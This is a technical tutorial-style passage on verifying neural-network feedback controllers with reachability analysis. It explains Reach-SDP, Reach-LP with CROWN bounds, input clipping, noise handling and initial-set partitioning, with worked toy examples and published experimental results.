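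Reach-SDP can return either a polytope or an ellipsoid. For a polytope, the user chooses the facet directions, and one SDP per direction minimises b. For an ellipsoid, a single SDP optimises the centre, orientation and size together to minimise the volume. This requires a standard reformulation because the original condition is not convex in the ellipsoid's parameters. Hu and colleagues recommend ellipsoids for systems with many state variables, where good facet directions are hard to find. In either case, the set for one step becomes the initial set for the next.

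### Input limits as two extra layers

Real motors have limits, so the plant may not receive exactly what the network outputs. If the control must stay between u_min and u_max, two more ReLU layers can clip it:

v = max(π(x) − u_min, 0) + u_min,

u = u_max − max(u_max − v, 0).

The first line raises any output below the lower limit to that limit, and the second lowers any output above the upper limit to that limit. With limits −1 and 1, an output of −2 gives v = −1 and u = −1, while an output of 0.5 is unchanged. Fazlyab and colleagues had used the same construction in 2019. It adds two neurons per control variable, and the clipped controller is still a ReLU network, so no new theory is needed. Hu and colleagues cover only limits that give each control variable its own interval.

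### The double integrator and the quadrotor

Hu and colleagues first tested Reach-SDP on the double integrator, the same plant as in the toy system. They generated 2,420 examples of states and controls using *model predictive control*, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. They then trained a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons to imitate these examples. The control had to stay within [−1, 1].

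The goal was to verify that every trajectory starting in [2.5, 3] × [−0.25, 0.25] reaches the square [−0.25, 0.25] × [−0.25, 0.25] after six steps without leaving the permitted range of positions and velocities. The polytopes had eight facet directions, four along the axes and four along the diagonals, so six steps took 48 SDPs. The computed sets fitted closely around the exact ones, and the method verified the property.

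The second test was a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose six state variables are its position and velocity in three dimensions. Its motion depends on the tangents of the pitch and roll angles. Using these tangents and the thrust as control variables makes the model linear, with gravity as the constant c. The network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and learned from 4,531 examples. The starting set was an ellipsoid reaching 0.05 from its centre along each position axis and 0.01 along each velocity axis. Over ten steps of 0.1 seconds, Reach-SDP proved that the drone ends in a given box of positions and stays within its limits on the way.

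In both tests, the networks and the starting sets were small. Hu and colleagues show the fit in plots but don't report running times or numerical errors.

Fazlyab and colleagues had also applied DeepSDP to a closed loop, with a plant similar to the double integrator and a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons. They showed that every state in the square with both coordinates between −0.65 and 0.65 is still in the square after one step. This one-step calculation therefore guarantees that a system starting in the square never leaves it.

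### Why the cost grows quickly

In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues tested semidefinite programming on networks alone, measuring both its benefit and the computation it required. They bounded the output of random networks with ten inputs, each free to vary by 0.2 in either direction, and averaged the results over 100 networks for each depth.

| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | SDP bound | LP bound | SDP time (seconds) |
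|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 7.62 | 8.26 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 50.60 | 34.18 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 368.65 | 78.95 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 3,004.9 | 164.63 |

With five layers, the linear-programming bound is almost 14 times as large as the semidefinite bound, but it took negligible time to compute. A mixed-integer program found the exact maximum, and its running time rose from 0.04 seconds for one layer to 26 seconds for two. The table gives no exact maximum for the deeper networks, so we can't tell from it how loose the semidefinite bound becomes there.

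The matrix in the SDP has a row and a column for every neuron, so the SDP takes more computation to solve as the network grows. For the quadrotor, v has 77 entries: 6 for the state, 64 for the hidden neurons, 6 for the input limits and 1 for the constant. Doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the number of matrix entries, and the number of operations a general-purpose solver performs on the matrix grows at least with the cube of its number of rows.

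The pair constraints add a multiplier for every pair of neurons. The quadrotor's 70 neurons form 2,415 pairs, while the triangle relaxation needs at most 210 inequalities. Fazlyab and colleagues say that including all pairs is infeasible even for medium-sized networks. They found that most pairs do not tighten the bound, and that dropping pairs within a layer did not visibly loosen it. Pairs across layers tightened the bound considerably in deep networks, but the researchers had no rule for choosing the useful ones in advance.

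Later work reduced the computation by exploiting zeros in the matrix. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) points out that each layer connects directly only to its neighbours, so most entries are zero if the program leaves out pairs of distant neurons. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (2022) proves that DeepSDP's matrix has a pattern of zeros that allows one large matrix condition to be split into smaller ones. For closed loops, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead replaces Reach-SDP's semidefinite program with a linear one.

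## The linear-programming method of 2021, step by step

A linear program can replace the semidefinite one because CROWN's affine bounds already tie the control to the state. They give each state its own range of possible controls, so the calculation no longer pairs a state with a control that the network produces only for other states. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* introduced Reach-LP, a method that uses these bounds. Later in 2021, Everett and colleagues extended it with a formula that makes the solver unnecessary for boxes.

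### The algorithm

Suppose R̄ₜ contains every state the system can be in at time t. The user chooses a list of facet directions for the next set. For each direction a, the method looks for a number γ such that aᵀx(t+1) ≤ γ whatever state in R̄ₜ the system starts from. It works as follows:

1. Run CROWN on the network with R̄ₜ as the input set. This gives affine bounds Φx + φ ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + ψ that hold for every x in R̄ₜ.
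2. Take a direction a and compute aᵀB, which has one entry per control variable. If entry j is positive or zero, a larger control uⱼ moves the next state further in the direction a, so take row j of the upper bound. If the entry is negative, take row j of the lower bound. Write the chosen rows together as Kx + k.
3. Substitute Kx + k for the control in the plant's equation. This gives aᵀx(t+1) ≤ pᵀx + r, where p = (A + BK)ᵀa and r = aᵀ(Bk + c). The right-hand side depends on x alone.
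4. Maximise pᵀx + r over R̄ₜ. If R̄ₜ is a polytope, this is a linear program. Its optimal value is γ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every direction. The next set R̄ₜ₊₁ consists of all x that satisfy aᵀx ≤ γ for every direction a and its γ. Return to step 1 with R̄ₜ₊₁.

The expression Kx + k is an affine controller, and A + BK is the closed-loop matrix of the plant under the linear control Kx. For each direction, Reach-LP replaces the network with the affine controller that moves the next state furthest in that direction. Opposite directions use opposite choices of bounds, so the left and right edges of a box come from different controllers.

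Step 2 adds no looseness beyond that of the affine bounds. At a fixed state x, the bounds restrict each control variable to its own interval, so a linear function of the controls is largest when each variable is at the upper or lower end of its interval, depending on the sign of its coefficient. The number γ is therefore the exact maximum of aᵀx(t+1) over all pairs of states and controls that the affine bounds allow.

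CROWN takes a box, or a ball in some other norm, as its input set. If R̄ₜ is a polytope of another shape, one can enclose it in a box and compute the affine bounds over the box. These bounds also hold on the polytope, so the linear program in step 4 can still optimize over the polytope itself.

The name CL-CROWN can be confusing. Everett and colleagues title their pseudocode for the algorithm "Closed-Loop CROWN Propagator", but in their experiments CL-CROWN is a simpler method. It uses CROWN to find one interval for each control, then applies that interval at every state. This is the 2018 scheme of separate intervals with a better bound on the network.

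### The toy system's first step

For the toy controller, the affine bounds over the starting square are

−(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1 ≤ π(x) ≤ −α(x₁ + x₂),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the slope of the lower line in the ReLU relaxation. A box needs four directions:

- For the right-hand edge, a = (1, 0) and aᵀB = 0.5, so step 2 selects the upper bound. Substitution gives x₁(t+1) ≤ (1 − α/2)(x₁ + x₂), which is at most 2 − α.
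- For the left-hand edge, a = (−1, 0) and aᵀB = −0.5, so step 2 selects the lower bound. This gives −x₁(t+1) ≤ −¾(x₁ + x₂) + ½, which is at most 2.
- For the top edge, a = (0, 1) and aᵀB = 1. The upper bound gives x₂(t+1) ≤ −αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, which is at most 1 for every α.
- For the bottom edge, a = (0, −1) and aᵀB = −1. The lower bound gives −x₂(t+1) ≤ x₁/2 − x₂/2 + 1, which is at most 2.

With α = 1, the result is the box [−2, 1] × [−2, 1], of area 9. With α = 0, it is [−2, 2] × [−2, 1], of area 12. Separate intervals gave a box of area 20, and the smallest box around the exact set has area 6.

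With α = 1, three of the four edges are exact. The fourth, the lowest velocity, comes out as −2 when it should be −1. The error comes from the corner (1, −1), where the triangle allows a leftward push of 1. No choice of α fixes this, because the bottom edge depends on the upper side of the triangle.

The right-hand edge does depend on α. Here u and |l| are equal, so CROWN's rule sets α = 1, which gives the smaller box. A slight change to the controller reverses the choice. If the neuron instead computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.1), its input lies in [−2.1, 1.9], so |l| is larger than u and the rule sets α = 0. The right-hand edge moves to 2, although the true maximum rises only from 1 to 1.05. The box's area is 11.8, compared with about 9.3 for α = 1.

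### Why the sets never miss a reachable state

The proof for one step follows the algorithm. Let x be any state in R̄ₜ and a any direction on the list. Then

aᵀf(x) = aᵀAx + aᵀBπ(x) + aᵀc
 ≤ aᵀAx + aᵀB(Kx + k) + aᵀc
 = pᵀx + r
 ≤ γ.

The first inequality holds because step 2 replaces the control by its upper bound where the entry of aᵀB is positive or zero and by its lower bound where the entry is negative, and neither replacement can lower the sum. The second holds because γ is the maximum of pᵀx + r over a set that contains x. Both inequalities hold for every direction, so f(x) satisfies all the inequalities that define R̄ₜ₊₁ and is therefore in that set.

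This extends to all time steps by induction. The sets R̄₀ and R₀ are equal, and if R̄ₜ contains Rₜ, then R̄ₜ₊₁ contains Rₜ₊₁ by the one-step result.

The proof requires only that the affine bounds hold on R̄ₜ, regardless of how they are found or how tight they are, so any other method that produces such bounds can replace CROWN. The proof does not depend on ReLU either, so Reach-LP also works for networks with smooth activation functions. The plant's matrices may change from one step to the next, as long as they are known.

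The bounds must hold on the current set, so step 1 has to run again at every time step. The toy system's lower bound, −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1, is valid on the starting square. At the state (2, 2), outside the square, the bound is −3 but the controller outputs −4. An algorithm that kept the old bounds after the set had grown could miss reachable states.

If R̄ₜ₊₁ lies inside R̄ₜ, the system can never leave R̄ₜ, so a single step can give a guarantee for unlimited time, as in the DeepSDP example. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* found such a set for a unicycle, a simple model of a vehicle with a position and a heading. The training procedure penalised changes between successive boxes, and the box for step 23 lay inside the box for step 22. The unicycle's motion is nonlinear, so CROWN had to bound the plant's sines and cosines as well as the network, but the recursion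 was the same.

### Boxes without a solver

If R̄ₜ is a box, step 4 has a closed-form solution. Let x̊ be the box's centre and εᵢ half its width along state variable i. Every state in the box has the form xᵢ = x̊ᵢ + εᵢζᵢ, with each ζᵢ between −1 and 1. The function to maximise becomes

pᵀx + r = pᵀx̊ + r + Σᵢ εᵢpᵢζᵢ.

As in interval arithmetic, each term of the sum can reach its own maximum. This is εᵢ|pᵢ|, at ζᵢ = 1 or ζᵢ = −1 depending on the sign of pᵢ, so

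γ = pᵀx̊ + r + Σᵢ εᵢ|pᵢ|.

The maximum is the function's value at the box's centre plus the sum of its coefficients' absolute values, each multiplied by the box's half-width in that coordinate. The toy system's starting square is centred at the origin and has half-widths of 1. For the bottom edge, p = (½, −½) and r = 1, so γ = 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, as before.

Everett and colleagues prove a more general version for balls in other norms. If the starting set is an ellipsoid with its axes along the coordinate axes and half-lengths εᵢ, the weighted sum becomes the square root of Σᵢ(εᵢpᵢ)². This is useful for the first step, but when the algorithm returns boxes, all later steps use the sum of absolute values.

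The formula gives exactly the same sets as a linear-programming solver, and in Everett and colleagues' tests it was more than ten times as fast. For a plant with d state variables, a box requires 2d directions, so each time step takes one run of CROWN followed by 2d short sums. For polytopes with other facet directions, the coordinates of x cannot vary independently within the set, so step 4 needs a solver.

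Since the closed form consists of simple arithmetic, a computer can also calculate how the box's edges change when the network's weights change. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* uses this during training, recomputing the boxes at every step and adjusting the weights to keep them small and away from obstacles. In one experiment, two unicycle controllers behaved almost identically in simulation, but the one trained with a heavier penalty on box volume had much tighter boxes. How loose the method is therefore depends on the network's weights as well as on how the vehicle moves.

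### A larger linear program, with every neuron as a variable

The linear program in step 4 is very small because its only variables are the state variables and its only constraints are the inequalities that define R̄ₜ. The network affects the program through K and k, which CROWN has already computed.

One could instead carry the whole network into the linear program, as Wong and Kolter did for classifiers. For the closed loop, this larger program would maximise

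aᵀ(Ax + B(Wₘhₘ₋₁ + bₘ) + c)

over x in R̄ₜ and over the inputs and outputs of all neurons, with the same constraints on the neurons as in their program. For the quadrotor on which Hu and colleagues tested Reach-SDP, the small program has 6 variables. The larger one has 76, even after one eliminates the neurons' inputs.

The larger program cannot give a looser bound if both use the same ranges l and u. CROWN's lower line, h ≥ αz, follows from the triangle's two lower sides, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, so any point that satisfies the larger program's constraints also satisfies the affine bounds. The converse is false because h ≥ αz does not imply both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z.

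For the toy system, the larger program gives the box [−2, 1] × [−2, 1], the same box as the smaller program with α = 1. The two programs differ only in directions other than the four that define a box. The table gives the upper bound γ for six directions, including two from the exact triangle.

| Direction a | Exact maximum | Larger LP | Small LP, α = 1 | Small LP, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
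| (−1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the direction (2, 1), the small program's bound is exact with α = 1 and far too high with α = 0. In the direction (−1, 1), the bound is exact only with α = 0. No single slope gives exact bounds in both directions, but the larger program does because it keeps both lower sides of the triangle.

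The difference comes from fixing one lower line per neuron, not from CROWN's shortcut of substituting backwards instead of calling a solver. Salman and colleagues describe CROWN as a greedy way to solve a linear program in which each neuron has exactly one upper and one lower line. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) proves that this greedy solution is optimal under certain conditions, one of which is that each neuron keeps the same lines throughout the calculation, including when the ranges of later neurons are computed. Without this condition, the greedy method and the linear program sometimes gave different bounds.

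One remedy is to choose α separately for each direction, which is sound because the proof treats each direction on its own. In the toy system, α = 1 for (2, 1) and α = 0 for (−1, 1) give exact bounds in both directions. The 2021 algorithm instead runs CROWN once per time step and uses the resulting pair of affine bounds for all directions. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that α-CROWN, which is more flexible, optimises the lower and upper bounds on an output independently, each with its own set of slopes.

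Bounding each control separately also loosens the bound when a plant has several controls. Suppose a network sends the same value −h to two controls, where h is the output of the toy neuron, and suppose aᵀB = (1, −1). The controls' effects in this direction always cancel, but Reach-LP takes the upper bound for the first control and the lower bound for the second. The difference between these bounds is 1 + z/2 − αz, where z is the neuron's input. It can be as large as 2 if α is 0 or 1, and is 1 if α is ½.

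This loss disappears if the backward substitution starts from aᵀx(t+1) instead of from each control, because the two coefficients of h then add up to zero before any relaxation. Li and colleagues do this when they treat the plant and the controller as a single function, and *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* does the same. For a plant with one control, such as the toy system, the change makes no difference if the slopes stay the same.

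Even a linear program with a variable for every neuron may improve little on faster bounds. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to solve such programs for image classifiers. They could prove the classifiers safe against changes to the input only slightly larger than those covered by Wong and Kolter's faster bound. The smallest changes known to fool the classifiers were still 1.5 to 5 times as large as those proved safe. These tests did not involve closed loops, where a small improvement at one step also shrinks the input set for the next.

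### Process noise and sensor noise

Real plants do not follow their equations exactly, and real sensors do not report the exact state. Everett and colleagues model both errors:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + c + ω(t),

y(t) = Cᵀx(t) + ν(t), u(t) = π(y(t)).

The *process noise* ω, such as a gust of wind, disturbs the motion. The controller receives the measurement y, which contains the *sensor noise* ν. The matrix C determines which combinations of state variables the sensors measure. The method needs only a lower and an upper limit for each entry of ω and ν, not probabilities for the noise.

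Three changes to the algorithm are necessary. First, CROWN must bound the network over all measurements that can occur, which form a larger set than R̄ₜ alone would produce. Second, the chosen bound on the control becomes Ky + k, so substituting y = Cᵀx + ν gives

aᵀx(t+1) ≤ aᵀ(A + BKCᵀ)x + aᵀ(Bk + c) + aᵀBKν + aᵀω.

Third, the last two terms must take their largest possible values. Each entry of ω takes its upper limit if the matching entry of a is positive and its lower limit if that entry is negative. The entries of ν are chosen in the same way, using the signs of the entries of aᵀBK. These largest values are constants, so the linear program stays the same size and the closed form still applies.

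The published formulas choose the process noise ω by the sign of aᵀB rather than the signs of a, although aᵀB has one entry per control and ω has one per state variable. In the toy system aᵀB is a single number, and for the direction (−1, 1) it is 0.5. If each entry of ω can vary by 0.1 either way, setting both to their upper limits would add −0.1 + 0.1 = 0 to the bound. The noise can add as much as 0.2, so the bound would be unsound. The two rules agree for the toy system's four box directions because both entries of B are positive. Implementations for other directions or plants should use the signs of a.

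Process noise of up to 0.1 in either direction moves each edge of the toy system's box outwards by 0.1. With α = 1, this gives [−2.1, 1.1] × [−2.1, 1.1]. Sensor noise of the same size, without process noise, gives [−2.1, 1.1] × [−2.2, 1.2]. The bottom edge moves by 0.2, and half of this comes directly from the term aᵀBKν. The other half comes from the relaxation, because the neuron's input range grows from [−2, 2] to [−2.2, 2.2], which raises the largest gap in its triangle from 1 to 1.1.

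Because the noise can take a new worst-case value at each step, the resulting sets contain every trajectory that any sequence of permitted noise values can produce. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* describes this as an advantage over Reach-SDP, which is not guaranteed to cover worst-case noise. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so Everett suggests choosing a confidence interval for it, but the guarantee then fails whenever the noise falls outside that interval.

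### Input limits

Suppose each control must stay between u_min and u_max. Clipping the affine bound Kx + k to these limits in step 2 is sound, because if one control is at least as large as another, it still is after clipping. But step 4 then involves maximising a clipped affine function, which is flat, then sloped, then flat again. This function is neither convex nor concave, so maximising it is in general not a linear program.

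The first version of Reach-LP applied only one limit to each bound, taking the smaller of the upper bound and u_max and the larger of the lower bound and u_min. A linear program can handle either expression with one extra variable. This fails if an upper bound falls below u_min somewhere, because the plant then receives u_min, which is more than the bound allows. Reach-LP stopped with an error in such cases. None occurred in the experiments, but the toy system with limits −1 and 1 would trigger the error, because with α = 1 the upper bound −(x₁ + x₂) is −2 at the corner (1, 1).

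Everett and colleagues later adopted Hu and colleagues' construction, which adds the limits to the network as two extra ReLU layers. The rest of the method applies unchanged, but CROWN must also relax the extra layers, and each unstable neuron in them adds another triangle.

In the toy system, the first extra neuron computes q = ReLU(1 − h), and the clipped control is q − 1. The second extra neuron is stable and adds no error. Since h lies in [0, 2], the input of the first one lies in [−1, 1], and its relaxation is

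0 ≤ q ≤ 1 − h/2.

The lower line here has slope 0, which Everett and colleagues recommend for the extra layers because it keeps the relaxed control within the limits. A slope of 1 would give q ≥ 1 − h and allow controls down to −2.

With slope 0 for the extra neuron and α = 1 for the original one, the control lies between −1 and −(x₁ + x₂)/2. The four directions give the box [−2.5, 1.5] × [−2, 1], which has area 12. The smallest box around the exact set for the clipped controller is [−2, 1.5] × [−1, 1], which has area 7.

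The extra layers loosen the bound on the left-hand edge. The computed edge moves from −2 to −2.5, although the limit can only weaken the leftward push and the true leftmost position remains −2. The new edge comes from the corner (−1, −1), where the controller does nothing. Without the extra layers, the lower bound on the control is exactly 0 at this corner. With them, the lower line is flat, so the bound no longer depends on the state and allows a full-strength push everywhere.

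In this example, a slope of 1 for the extra neuron would be better. It gives the box [−2, 1.5] × [−2, 1], of area 10.5, even though it allows some controls that the motor cannot deliver. In other cases, slope 0 is better. Both slopes give sound bounds, so one can compute γ with each and keep the smaller value for every direction, but this requires running CROWN twice.

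## Splitting the initial set, and what the 2021 experiments measured

A ReLU's relaxation becomes tighter as its input range shrinks. The largest gap in the triangle, −lu/(u − l), is at most a quarter of the range's width, and it disappears once zero is no longer strictly inside the range. Splitting the initial set into small pieces and running Reach-LP on each one can take advantage of this without changing the algorithm.

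### A uniform grid

The simplest form of *partitioning* divides the initial set into a grid of equal cells. Everett and colleagues run Reach-LP for all N steps with each cell as the initial set, then take the union of the resulting sets at each step as the over-approximation. This is sound because every starting state lies in some cell, and the sets computed from that cell contain the whole trajectory from that state.

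Splitting the toy system's starting square into four cells reduces the relaxation error. In the cell [0, 1] × [0, 1], x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the neuron is always on. In [−1, 0] × [−1, 0], the neuron is always off. Reach-LP therefore bounds both cells without relaxation error. The neuron is still unstable in the other two cells, but its input now lies in [−1, 1] instead of [−2, 2], so the largest gap falls from 1 to 0.5. The lowest velocity still comes from the corner (1, −1), where the bound improves from −2 to −1.5.

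| Cells | Lower bound on x₂ | Area of the union |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 9 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 5.25 |
| 16 | −1.25 | 3.94 |
| Exact set | −1 | 3 |

The smallest single box around the exact set has area 6. With four cells, the union of boxes is already smaller because it can follow a slanted edge in steps.

The benefit grows over time, because the next step also starts from a smaller set for each cell. After two steps, Reach-LP without splitting gives the box [−4, 2] × [−3, 1], of area 24. The sets from the four cells all fit in the box [−3, 0.75] × [−1.75, 1], of area 10.3. The smallest box around the exact set has area 5.25.

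This method tracks each cell's states and controls together for the whole run, whereas Xiang and Johnson's 2018 cells tightened only the range of controls.

*Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* proves that the output range interval arithmetic computes for a network is wider than the true range by at most a constant times the width of the input box. For a ReLU network, the constant is the product of the norms of the weight matrices. The constant can be large, but it does not depend on the box, so the excess width shrinks to zero as the cells do.

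### The cost in many dimensions

In the toy system, a grid with k cells along each side gives a lower bound of −1 − 1/k on the velocity. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many cells, and with d state variables it would take 2ᵈ times as many.

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, used such grids for networks on their own and gave a formula for the number of cells. A box in n dimensions with sides of length 1 needs ⌈1/(2δ)⌉ⁿ cells of half-width δ, where the brackets mean rounding up. With four cells per axis, the double integrator needs 16 cells and a quadrotor with six state variables needs 4,096.

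Only the variables that are uncertain at the start count toward the exponent. Everett therefore recommends partitioning for systems with few state variables, or for larger systems in which only a few are uncertain. By contrast, most methods for bounding a network work well with many inputs, and researchers have run them on image classifiers.

### Splitting where the bound is loose

A uniform grid wastes effort on cells that do not affect the outer edge of the result. With the toy system's initial set split into 16 cells, the neuron is unstable in only four, and just one of these pushes the bottom edge below −1.

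*Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* uses simulation to avoid unnecessary splitting. For a network on its own, the method computes the outputs for sample inputs and draws a box around them. It then bounds the network's output over the whole input set, which is the first cell. If the bound for a cell lies inside the sampled box, the method stops splitting that cell, because smaller cells there cannot shrink the overall range. Otherwise it cuts the cell in half and bounds both halves, until the cells reach a minimum width. In a test on a robot arm with two joints, the method needed 397 cells and 0.14 seconds, while a uniform grid needed 16,384 cells and 4.43 seconds to find the same range.

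*Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020) changed the order of the splits. Its greedy rule always splits the cell whose bound lies furthest outside the sampled box. The paper also replaced interval arithmetic with CROWN and other tighter methods. For a random network with two inputs, 50 hidden neurons and two outputs, two seconds of computation produced 280 cells and an enclosing convex shape 1.8% too large. With the earlier order and the same CROWN bounds, the error was more than four times as large.

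The greedy order is not always better. In another test, Everett and colleagues allowed each method up to 100 runs of CROWN on random networks with two inputs and 100 hidden neurons. The greedy order had a larger average error than the earlier order when the aim was a tight box (0.053 against 0.012), but a smaller one when the aim was a tight convex hull (0.067 against 0.109).

In the same test, the error grew quickly with dimension. For networks with four inputs and ten outputs, 100 runs of CROWN with the greedy rule reduced the box's error from 4 billion to 552, which is still far from tight. Part of that error comes from measuring volume in ten dimensions, where a box twice as long as it should be along every axis has 1,024 times the correct volume.

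For the closed loop, Everett and colleagues adapted the greedy rule as follows:

1. Draw random starting states, simulate them for N steps, and draw a box around the simulated states at each step.
2. Run Reach-LP from the whole initial set.
3. Pick the cell whose set at the last step extends furthest beyond the sampled box.
4. If the cell's sets lie inside the sampled boxes at every step, keep the cell as it is. Otherwise cut it in half and run Reach-LP from both halves.
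5. Return to step 3 until no cells are left to split or a limit on time or runs is reached.

The samples determine only where to split the initial set. The cells always cover the whole set and Reach-LP bounds each one, so a poor sample can waste time but cannot make the result unsound.

For the toy system's first step, suppose the samples fill the true box [−2, 1] × [−1, 1] and each split halves the longer side of a cell, or its x₁ side if both are equal. Five splits give six cells and a lower bound of −1.25 on the velocity. A uniform grid needs 16 cells for the same bound. Three more splits give nine cells and a bound of −1.125, for which the grid needs 64 cells. The algorithm also bounds the cells it later splits, so the nine cells take 17 runs, and the reduction in running time is a little smaller than the reduction in cells.

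Both closed-loop versions split only the initial set, although the reachable set computed from a cell can grow large again later. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) splits the set again at every time step. To save time, it runs CROWN on coarse cells and then divides them further to bound the plant's motion.

### Six methods on the double integrator

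Everett and colleagues tested partitioning on the double integrator. They trained the controller the way Hu and colleagues had, with the same input limits, but used a smaller network with two hidden layers of 5 neurons. The comparison covered five time steps.

The 2021 experiments measured error as the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1. An error of 0 means the two areas are equal, and an error of 34 means the computed set has 35 times the area of the box.

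| Method | Runtime (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| CL-SG-IBP | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 670.26 | 12 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 0.263 | 34 |

CL-CROWN and CL-SG-IBP bound the controls separately from the states. CL-SG-IBP finds the range of controls using interval arithmetic with simulation-guided splitting, but its error is still 44 times that of Reach-LP. Bounding the network carefully therefore does not make up for ignoring how the control depends on the state.

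Reach-LP ran about 2,500 times as fast as Reach-SDP, with an error 7.7 times as large. The published table's caption gives the speed-up as 4,000, which doesn't match the table's figures. Splitting the initial set into 16 cells made Reach-LP about 15 times slower and cut its error by a factor of 47. With splitting, Reach-LP was still about 160 times as fast as unsplit Reach-SDP, and its error was one sixth as large. Everett's tutorial reprints the table but describes the split version as seven times tighter, with 4,000 times less computation.

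Comparing a split method with an unsplit one favours the split one. When both used 16 cells, Reach-SDP had about a third of Reach-LP's error but took 670 seconds, roughly 2,500 times as long. Reach-LP could bound some 40,000 cells in that time, a grid of about 200 by 200. With two state variables, it therefore makes sense to use the time for more cells instead of a tighter relaxation. With six state variables, however, 40,000 cells allow fewer than six per axis.

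The errors are measured against simulated states because nobody computed the exact sets. Random samples rarely reach the extreme corners, so the box around them is somewhat too small and the errors are somewhat too large. But because the reference is a box, the errors leave out the extra area that any box adds to the exact set. In the toy system, the tightest possible box would have an error of 0 even though it has twice the area of the exact set.

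### The tenfold gain in half the time

The earlier conference paper, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, reported different figures for the same plant and network size:

| Method | Runtime (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | 20.31 | 206 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 347.14 | 19.35 |
| Reach-LP | 0.63 | 848 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 9.87 | 19.87 |

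Its headline result was a tenfold reduction in conservatism in half the computation time. This again compares Reach-LP with 16 cells, which had an error of 19.87 and took 9.87 seconds, to Reach-SDP without splitting, which had an error of 206 and took 20.31 seconds. A figure caption swaps the two factors, describing the method as ten times faster and twice as tight. When both methods used 16 cells, their errors were almost equal and Reach-LP was 35 times as fast.

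Between the two papers, Reach-LP's runtime without splitting fell from 0.63 to 0.017 seconds. Much of this speedup probably comes from the closed-form solution for boxes, which Everett and colleagues found to be faster than the solver with 1, 4 and 16 cells. However, the error rose from 848 to 1,590, probably in part because of the two extra ReLU layers for the input limits. Reach-SDP's runtime doubled, so the two sets of timings are not directly comparable.

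The conference paper also tested whether each method could prove that the system ends in the square [−0.25, 0.25] × [−0.25, 0.25] after five steps and avoids a region with x₁ ≥ 0.35. Reach-LP without splitting was inconclusive. The other three methods succeeded, including Reach-LP with the initial set split into 16 cells. Reach-SDP succeeded despite an error of 206 because the error is relative to an area that becomes very small when the controller drives all trajectories close together.

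### Working backwards from a target

Partitioning also helps with the reverse problem, *backward reachability*, which is finding the states from which the system will enter a given target set. Everett and colleagues first ignore the network and find a box containing every state from which some permitted control leads to the target. They then compute CROWN's affine bounds over this box and keep only the states that reach the target under every control within those bounds. If the target is a goal set, the system is certain to reach it from these states.

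When the box is large, CROWN's bounds are loose, and there may be no certified states. On the double integrator, with [2.5, 3] × [−0.25, 0.25] as the target, a 2 × 2 grid left clear gaps in the set of certified states. Finer grids, up to 16 × 16, filled in much more of the set.

If the target is a region to avoid, guaranteeing safety requires an over-approximation of the states that lead there. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) computes one with a guided splitting rule that limits both the number of cells and how small they can get. Rober, Everett and colleagues found in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) that splitting only the box of possible earlier states leaves an error that remains however many cells are used. They overcome this limit by also splitting the target.

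### Deeper networks, noise and 270 state variables

The conference paper tested how runtime depends on depth, using networks with 1 to 10 hidden layers of 5 neurons each. Reach-LP's runtime rose only from 0.6 to 0.74 seconds, while Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds for ten layers. The paper describes Reach-SDP's growth as apparently exponential, but general-purpose semidefinite solvers run in polynomial time, and a steep polynomial can look exponential over ten points. The deepest network had only 50 hidden neurons. The test measured only runtime, but relaxation error usually grows with depth, as it did in Fazlyab and colleagues' tests on random networks.

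The quadrotor test used the same plant and network size as Hu and colleagues' test, but added sensor noise of up to 0.001 and process noise of up to 0.005 to every state variable. Everett and colleagues computed boxes for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, in 0.11 seconds, compared with 4.89 seconds for the conference version, which used a solver. In the position plots, the boxes stay reasonably close to the simulated states, with and without noise. Splitting each axis of the initial set into four would raise the runtime to about seven and a half minutes if every cell took as long as the whole set.

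On the double integrator, every method's error grew from step to step. The experiments ran for only five or twelve steps, so they leave out much of the difficulty of bounding where a vehicle can go over minutes of flight. Everett and colleagues call this accumulation of error an open problem and suggest computing the reachable set for several steps at once.

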